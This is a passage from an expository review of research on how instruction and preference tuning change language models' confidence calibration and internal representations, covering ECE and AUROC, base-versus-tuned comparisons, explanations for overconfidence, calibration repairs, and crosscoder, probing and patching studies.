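Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.5, of which 26 are right (52%), and 50 with confidence 0.9, of which 44 are right (88%). Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.02 in each group, so the ECE is 0.02. A tuned version gives all 100 answers with confidence 0.95 and gets 75 right, for an ECE of 0.20. Tuning has raised accuracy from 70% to 75% but made calibration much worse. If a user double-checks every answer with confidence below 0.9, 6 of the base model's mistakes go unchecked,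 compared with all 25 of the tuned model's.

Confidence can have a low ECE and still not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. If the tuned model's confidence were always 0.75, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't use it to pick out the 25 mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the base model in this example and 0.5, no better than chance, for a model whose confidence never varies. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The base model scores 0.178 and the tuned model 0.228, so the base model does better on this measure even though it is less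 accurate.

### Where the confidence comes from

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer from the confidence it states when asked, as in "I am 80% sure". A model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on the other. Most users see only the text, so stated confidence matters more to them. Software that decides when to pass a question to a person can use token probabilities if it has access to them. In another method, called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "true".

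OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that RLHF had made the model's calibration worse, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recent evidence below comes mainly from outside researchers working with open models.

### Base and tuned models compared

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their tuned releases. They used MMLU's multiple-choice questions and collected each model's confidence in all four options. They ran the tuned models both with their chat template and with the plain prompt that the base models received. These are the ECEs, averaged over the six pairs:

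| Source of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words ("high", "low") | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made calibration worse in every row, even though it raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, or 73% with the template. The errors for stated confidence are large partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that states high confidence in every option scores badly. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly free-form questions and found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.29 against 0.37.

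In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 questions with short factual answers, drawn from two trivia and encyclopaedia datasets. Tuning raised the ECE of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264 and that of Qwen3-8B from 0.042 to 0.400. Confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, rose from 56 to 560 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B.

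The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain because the main results and the appendix disagree. In the main results, the tuned models were 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base models. If Mistral-Nemo was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the loss of accuracy accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.25 increase. A breakdown in the appendix shows accuracy rising after tuning and gives different counts of confident errors. But ECE rises sharply in both sets of figures, so the direction of the effect is clear.

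A high token probability can also overstate a model's confidence in its answer. If each token of a three-token answer has probability 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.86. Tuning may also concentrate probability on one phrasing without raising the model's confidence in the fact. Huang and colleagues partly ruled this out by sampling ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. For 68% of these questions, the tuned models kept giving the same false answer. A measure of how much sampled answers agree in meaning also separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones.

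However, tuned models retain some ability to rank their answers by likely correctness. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked five tuned models whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This comparison separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86. So a yes-or-no question can help identify a tuned model's correct answers even where agreement between repeated samples no longer does.

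### Who appears to give the answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a tuned model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Then they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

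Sycophancy should produce the opposite result, since a model that deferred to the user would be more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. But in the main test they inserted each of the four options, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen. In the percentage version, the question also referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

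Models were overconfident whether the answers were in the assistant's turn or the user's. The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Average confidence added up to 198–315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. Because three of every four options are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration on this test. The effect on ECE also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, which had no list of options, though it nearly vanished for the larger Qwen3 model on maths.

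### Why tuned models are overconfident

The chat format is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can remove the template without changing the weights. On MMLU, about five-sixths of the increase in ECE for token probabilities remained without the template (0.13 of 0.16). Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights, but their counts of confident errors give weaker support:

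| Model | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question | Share of increase left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Removing the template eliminated most of the increase in two of the three models. The bare question also lacked the two worked examples in the base model's prompt, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights. The template seems to have little effect on average calibration in multiple-choice tests, but a considerable effect on how many wrong short answers have confidence above 0.95.

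Preference tuning could cause overconfidence by concentrating probability on favoured answers. In the earlier immigration example, an answer that 60% of raters preferred came to make up 98% of the model's answers. If raters prefer an answer 60% of the time because it is right 60% of the time, the same tuning would raise its probability to 98% and make the model overconfident by 38 points. Reward models can make this worse because they often favour confident replies, whether or not they are correct, as Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2025.

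DPO has a related weakness. Its loss on a pair of answers keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens. Contradictory labels on the same pair would stop the widening at a finite gap, but a dataset usually contains each pair only once. Huang and colleagues tested the effect by running DPO on a tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes over the data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

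So widening the gap causes some overconfidence, but it is probably not the main cause in ordinary training, which rarely makes ten passes over the same pairs. After one pass, the cap removed only 2.4% of the confident errors, and ordinary DPO hardly widened the gaps in Qwen3-8B. Even with the cap, the ECE of Mistral-7B rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes.

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, that developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

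This explains why a model would answer instead of saying "I don't know". It explains misleading probabilities less well, because a model could guess and still state only 10% confidence in its guess. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under scoring rules that differ only in how they treat "I don't know". Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues made that comparison.

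### Instruction tuning or the later stages

Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration more. Chiwei Zhu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that instruction tuning and synthetic data were the main causes of poor calibration. Xie and colleagues argue that supervised training encourages calibration, while reinforcement learning and DPO damage it.

Their argument rests on the training objectives. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and answer A is right for 60% of them. If it gives A with probability $p$ and the only alternative with probability $1-p$, its average next-token loss on correct answers is $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.6$, so training on this loss makes the model's probability match its accuracy. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$. This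 is highest at $p = 1$, so training on this reward makes the model always give A. A KL penalty would moderate the push toward $p = 1$.

Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by following the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through its training checkpoints. They again counted an answer as confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. The last column shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

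| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% (63) | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Instruction tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, a larger proportional increase than either later stage caused. But DPO and reinforcement learning together added 594 of the 789 extra errors, so either side of the dispute could cite this experiment. The count of confident errors is also misleading when answers change in length. In a Mistral lineage, the count fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, largely because the model had begun to answer in full sentences, whose less predictable wording lowered the average probability. DPO then raised the count to 655.

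Expected calibration error (ECE) gives clearer evidence that most of the miscalibration comes from instruction tuning. Tan and colleagues measured ECE for OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, one of the two datasets in the Tülu comparison. It was 0.163 after instruction tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. When they used the base model's probabilities to score the final model's answers, ECE was only 0.027. If the base model's ECE on its own answers was about the same, instruction tuning caused nearly three-quarters of the total increase. The later stages may have more effect on errors made with near certainty than on the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

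Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the objectives. They took Qwen3-4B, whose developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three separate ways on the same data. These are the averages over seven tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
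| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training was clearly the best for calibration, but the other two methods both lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO lowered the AUROC. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the contrast when it describes both methods as degrading reliability.

Unlike ordinary instruction tuning, the supervised training also used data that covered all seven test tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the model could learn when its answers were likely to be wrong. Instruction data usually pair each question with one confident answer from someone who knew it, so the model minimizes its loss by answering just as confidently, even about facts it never learned. This difference probably explains why the same objective harmed calibration in OLMo 2 and improved it in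 Qwen3-4B.

### Repairs and what they cost

Asking a tuned model to admit doubt can lose many correct answers. When Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, it kept only 65% of its correct answers, and the instruction removed only 5.6% of its confident errors. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score takes one extra query and can't reduce accuracy, because the answer already exists. On MMLU, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

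*BaseCal* uses the base model to score confidence in a tuned model's answer. The base model reads the question and answer, and the score is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.173 to 0.031. Across three tuned models and five datasets, it cut the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16. Accuracy stays the same because the answers don't change, but every answer needs an extra pass through the base model.

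To avoid that pass, Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal states to the base model's. The map did almost as well, with an average ECE of 0.19, and training it required questions but no correct answers. Either version needs at least part of the base model's weights, which users of closed models don't have. The repair is also incomplete. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.53 to 0.30.

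Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, adjusted stated confidence by changing a model's internal states. They averaged a base model's internal states when it stated high confidence, subtracted the average for low confidence, and used the difference as a direction to add to or subtract from its states. The direction still worked in the tuned versions of all three models they tried. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average stated confidence was 88% without adjustment, 96% with the direction added, and 11% with it subtracted.

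To improve calibration, the method first predicts from a model's internal states how likely the model is to solve each problem, then pushes its stated confidence towards that prediction. On the MATH benchmark, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results appear to come from base models, so they don't establish that the full method works after tuning.

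The adjustment reduced accuracy when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Miao and Ungar therefore asked for confidence separately, which does not change the solution but adds computation. In their evaluation, they averaged 50 samples for each confidence score. The method also needs labelled problems to learn the prediction.

Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it can affect the answers as well as the confidence. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, average accuracy rose by 3.8 points, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 1.7 points. The source of the training answers also made a large difference to accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained on the human-written solutions in a set of maths problems, accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training instead on correct solutions written by the model itself raised accuracy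 from 92.5% to 94.6%.

Better calibration also made it easier to control how often the model consulted documents. On TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues let the model consult them only when its confidence was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it did so for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always consulting them. Before the extra tuning, most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions for which it consulted documents from 25% to 31%. All of the test tasks also appeared in the training data, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

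## What changes inside the model, and whether it becomes easier to interpret

Miao and Ungar raised or lowered models' stated confidence using a direction taken from base models, and it still worked after tuning. Tuning had therefore preserved at least that part of the models' internal representations. If it preserves most of them, researchers can study a base model and apply what they learn to the assistant made from it. If tuning also makes the representations easier to interpret, researchers may be able to check what information an assistant contains without relying on what it writes.

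### Tools for looking inside

A language model has several dozen layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an internal state, at every token. The state at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model produces its next token from the state at the last token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from the model's internal states. If the probe works on new sentences, the states contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, though the model may never use it.

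A sparse autoencoder rewrites each internal state of the model as the sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly. If those texts have something in common, such as a request for harmful instructions, the direction is a feature they can name. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once, so researchers can see which features the models share.

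Probes and dictionaries show only what the states contain. Activation patching, the method behind Causal Faithfulness, tests whether a state affects the output by copying it from one run into another.

### Features that only the tuned model seems to have

Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It reads both models' states for the same text $x$ and computes one activation $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, which is zero for most features. It then rebuilds each model's state from that model's own directions (leaving out constant terms):

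$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model's state, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

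The score is 0.5 if the directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. Features that score above 0.9 count as tuned-only, and researchers suspected that these were concepts that tuning had introduced.

Many of these features were not unique to the tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the overcount to the penalty that keeps activations sparse, which increases with the combined length of each active feature's two directions. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. Its score should be 0.85, below the cut-off. With squared error and a penalty of 0.6 per unit of length, the crosscoder minimizes its loss by storing 0.7 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model, which raises the score to 1.

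The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature, since the total length is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they measured how well each tuned-only feature could explain the base model's states. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length but limits the number of active features to an average of 100. Storing one concept as two features then counts twice toward that limit.

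In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original method labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most were also present in the base model. BatchTopK applied this label to fewer features, was right about most of them, and found more features that were truly unique to the chat version.

Many of the genuine features are easy to name. One activates on questions about the model's own experiences, reaching 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another activates on false statements by the user. Several relate to refusal, including one that activates on a remark about disliking French people but not on a request for bomb-making instructions.

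Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added them to the base model's middle-layer state, ran the result through the tuned model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the tuned model's. For the first nine tokens they scored, adding the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features that was more specific to the tuned model closed 50% of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6%. The full dictionary closed 78% of the gap for those tokens, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the state that the dictionary did not rebuild contained at least as much information about the tuned model's behaviour as the part it rebuilt.

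The gap was more than three times larger for those early tokens than over the full response, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that tuning changes the start of an answer most. Much of the difference also occurs at the chat template's tokens, where about 40% of the tuned-only features mainly activate. Copying the tuned model's states at those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more tuned-specific half of the features.

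A crosscoder therefore gives researchers a sensible place to start looking for the effects of chat tuning, but it can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that now activates on different texts. The study also covered only one layer of small models and did not compare how interpretable the base and tuned models are overall.

### Preference methods have different effects

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-tuning methods on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. Three of them, PPO, DPO and SimPO, also appeared in the experiments on value drift. Of the other three, ORPO combines instruction tuning with a penalty on the rejected answer, KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above the average of several answers to the same prompt.

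For each version of a model, they trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the difference between the model's final internal states for the two answers. The table shows the change in the probes' performance alongside scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test on which GPT-5.4-mini graded 80 turns per model.

| Method | Preference probes | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
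| Before preference tuning | – | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 |
| DPO | worse on Llama and Qwen | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 |
| ORPO | worse on Llama and Qwen | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 |
| KTO | better | 6.31 | 7.28 | 4.70 |
| GRPO | better, but less than KTO | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 |
| PPO | about the same | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 |
| SimPO | about the same | 6.62 | 7.33 | 4.59 |

DPO is the most informative case because it made preferred and rejected answers harder for probes to separate inside both Llama and Qwen, while leaving the models' conversation scores almost unchanged. ORPO badly damaged Llama, so the weaker probe results there could be due to that damage.

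Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders, and their results suggested that DPO rotated many shared features while ORPO weakened them. They attribute the loss of separability to objectives that directly optimise the difference in log-probability between two answers. They contrast these with methods that improve the model iteratively, in which they include SimPO. But SimPO also optimises that difference and was trained on the same fixed pairs as DPO, so this explanation doesn't fit the results.

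Their evidence from sparse autoencoders is weaker. They trained each autoencoder on only 200,000 tokens. They also give the dictionary size as 4,096 but track features numbered as high as 15,132, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison covers only the effect of further preference tuning. It also tests only how easily a linear probe can read from a model's states which answer people would prefer. This became harder after DPO and easier after KTO. The information could still be present after DPO in a form that a linear probe misses. The comparison does not show whether the model's truthfulness, reasons or intentions became easier to read, or whether the model uses the information that the probes found.

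### Information that the answers don't use

A model can contain the right information and still answer wrongly. The step from internal information to answer is called the readout. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, tests whether tuning changes the information or the readout by comparing six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their tuned versions.

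The first task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. There were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock gave the base and tuned models the same plain prompt and compared the log-probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human". The measure of accuracy is d′ (d-prime), which here is a transformation of the AUROC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

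The AUROC here measures how well the "AI" scores rank AI texts above human ones, and $z$ converts it into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance level, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 76%, and −1 to 24%. A negative d′ means that the model ranks human texts above AI texts more often than not. A general bias towards answering "human" can't cause this, because it shifts the scores of all texts equally.

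Probes separated the texts well, with median d′ values of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for news and 3.70 for textbooks. The models' answers separated them much less well, and tuning lowered the answers' d′ further in 14 of 18 comparisons. This table gives d′ before and after tuning.

| Model | Chats | News | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
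| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The mean change was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. In the clearest case, Gemma 3 12B on textbooks, the AUROC fell from about 88% to 68%. The average effect persisted across three wordings of the prompt (−0.29), but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three. The effect concerns how strongly a model prefers one answer, not the answer a user would see. In most conditions, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text.

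Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the unused information was not deep knowledge about AI writing. The models seem to have relied on the wrong cues. On the chats, most tuned models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection actually used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of formal AI prose. Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt helped many models, both base and tuned, but the tuned models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

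Tuning also changed how the models used background information. If a judge learns that 80% of the texts come from an AI instead of 20%, the odds of "AI" should rise by a factor of 16 for every text. On a log scale, the base models' odds shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. Five of the six tuned models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, partly because their log-odds had become more extreme overall.

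The second task gave the opposite result. Models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", taken from 748 public pairs, each with one true and one false statement. The highest possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06* | 3.46 |
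| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97* | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

\* The Gemma base models gave the words "True" and "False" little of their probability, so these values are uncertain.

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus seem to have ignored the "not" in negated statements. A probe trained on simple statements such as "Bokaro is in India" ranked negated ones in the wrong order, as it would if it detected only whether the city and country belong together. After instruction tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. A probe trained directly on negated statements ranked them perfectly even in the base models, so those models held the information that their answers did not use.

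Choosing a software tool may be another case. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could identify the right tool for a request from the internal states of Gemma and Llama base models that were bad at calling tools. However, a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well, so the states may just have contained the topic. Averages of internal states from a base model also kept most of their accuracy when used to identify the tool in its tuned version, and vice versa. This supports applying findings from one version to the other.

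### Locating the change

OLMo 2 and Apertus have published checkpoints for each stage. On the textbook summaries, both models got worse during instruction tuning, and later stages changed little. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and ended at −0.44, while Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. This pattern did not hold everywhere. For example, a version of OLMo 3 got worse on the chats only at the DPO stage.

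Laubrock then used model stitching, joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. If tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer, a hybrid should behave like the model that supplied its upper layers. In Apertus, the hybrids instead followed the model that supplied their lower layers. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the instruction-tuned model, d′ was 0.59, at least as good as the base model; with the sources swapped, it was −0.50. Both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching creates some effects of its own. On factual statements that tuning had barely affected, hybrids stayed close to the originals.

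Patching showed where in the prompt the difference sat. The prompt presented the text first and the question afterwards. Laubrock copied states between the two versions of Apertus at layer 16, halfway through the network, with these results on the textbook summaries:

| States copied | Tuned model with base states | Base model with tuned states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| The text being judged | −0.11 | 0.43 |
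| The question after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Copying the states of the text made almost no difference, while copying those of the question made each model perform like the other, or worse in the case of the base model. OLMo 2 behaved similarly. By the middle of the network, then, the effect of tuning was in the question's states, which take up information from the text, and no longer in the text's own states. Minder and colleagues found something similar at the template tokens. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, so the effect may occur wherever a prompt states its task.

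Tuning can also change how a model represents the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's states accounted for part of the decline. For negated statements, copying only the statement's states at layer 12 from the tuned OLMo 2 into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use these states correctly, so in this case tuning had mainly changed the information in the states rather than how later layers read it. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%.

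The results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Probes trained on one version's text states usually worked on the other version too, so tuning left much of the representation intact. But tuning changed more than format, since the changes began in early or middle layers and made some judgments much better or worse.

In these models, tuning also made authorship harder to read at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Probes trained on one version of a model, tuned or untuned, worked much less well on the other. Even freshly trained probes did worse on the tuned model in four of the six families, on at least one collection of texts. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.52 on news and 0.90 on textbooks.

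### How 2,000 examples can redirect an answer

Tuning may improve a model's ability to make a judgment if the training data contain valid examples of that judgment. Laubrock ran a keyword search on OLMo 2's instruction data, about 939,000 conversations, and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. He also ran an experiment, because a keyword search can miss requests and a correlation across a few tasks is weak evidence.

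He tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments of German news texts. The added judgments asked about authorship and had correct labels, random labels, or labels that called the more formal texts AI. A further group asked about the topic of the same texts instead. These are the resulting d′ values:

| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Formal = AI | Random labels | Topic question |
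|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbooks, but made them worse than guessing on the chats. The model still held the information about the chats, since probes separated them with a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before training. But it had learned to use cues that mark AI news, and those cues lead to wrong answers on short messages.

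To check this message by message, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the untouched base model and applied it to the 300 chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A word-count classifier trained on the same news correlated less strongly with the answers, at 0.32. So the training seems to have connected the answer to a signal that the base model already contained.

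The experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine how a model uses the information it has, but it doesn't explain the original decline. The official instruction tuning lowered d′ to about −0.5 on newspaper segments and textbooks, whereas 20,000 of the same conversations had almost no effect. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may have less of this problem. In a pilot with the chats, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely labeled a message as AI-written, even when it had written the message itself, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages well above chance. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked them below chance. Other researchers can repeat the work on negation but not the main authorship tests, because the German texts are private or under copyright.

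Auditors benefit from comparing a probe's results with the model's answers, because either can mislead alone. A model may not use information that a probe decodes perfectly, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues identified a small subspace of representations that a model can put into words, and post-training shapes what that subspace contains. A probe could therefore find information that the model is unable to report. Laubrock didn't test whether authorship is an example.

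### Whether human-like concepts are easier to interpret

Tuning might also help interpretability by making a model's concepts more like ours. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model made 35,000 choices about 128 everyday objects. The researchers turned each model's choices into a map on which similar objects lie close together, then measured how much of the variation in a human map that map explained. The human map came from 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people.

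Instruction-tuned models matched the human map significantly better than other models ($t = 5.11$). The $t$ value means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. Instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors of a good match, while the number of parameters had little influence. Tuned models also grouped objects more clearly into categories. The models differed in other ways besides tuning, although the researchers used a regression to adjust for this.

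The bigger problem is that Studdiford and colleagues inferred the maps from the models' answers instead of their internal states. They had a good reason, since nobody knows which layer to compare across so many designs. But the base models had to follow an instruction to reply with only an item's name, which is the kind of skill instruction tuning teaches. If a base model sometimes ignored the question, its map would be noisy even if its concepts were as human-like as the tuned model's. Laubrock's results make this a serious possibility, because they show the same information producing good or bad answers depending on the readout.

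Even if tuning does make a model's concepts more human-like, that would only partly help researchers interpret the model. A feature that groups lions with tigers is easier to name than one that follows a pattern no person would recognise. But two models that group concepts identically could still compute their answers in completely different ways, and one of them could spread each concept over hundreds of directions. A familiar label can also make a feature seem broader than it is, as with the refusal feature that responds to prejudice but not to bombs.

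A direct test would be to build dictionaries of equal quality for a base model and its tuned version, then measure how well a short description of each feature predicts when it activates. If being more human-like makes a model easier to interpret, the features of the more human-like model should be easier to predict. Minder and colleagues used automated scores of this kind to compare two crosscoders rather than the base and tuned models.

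## Training models to report on themselves

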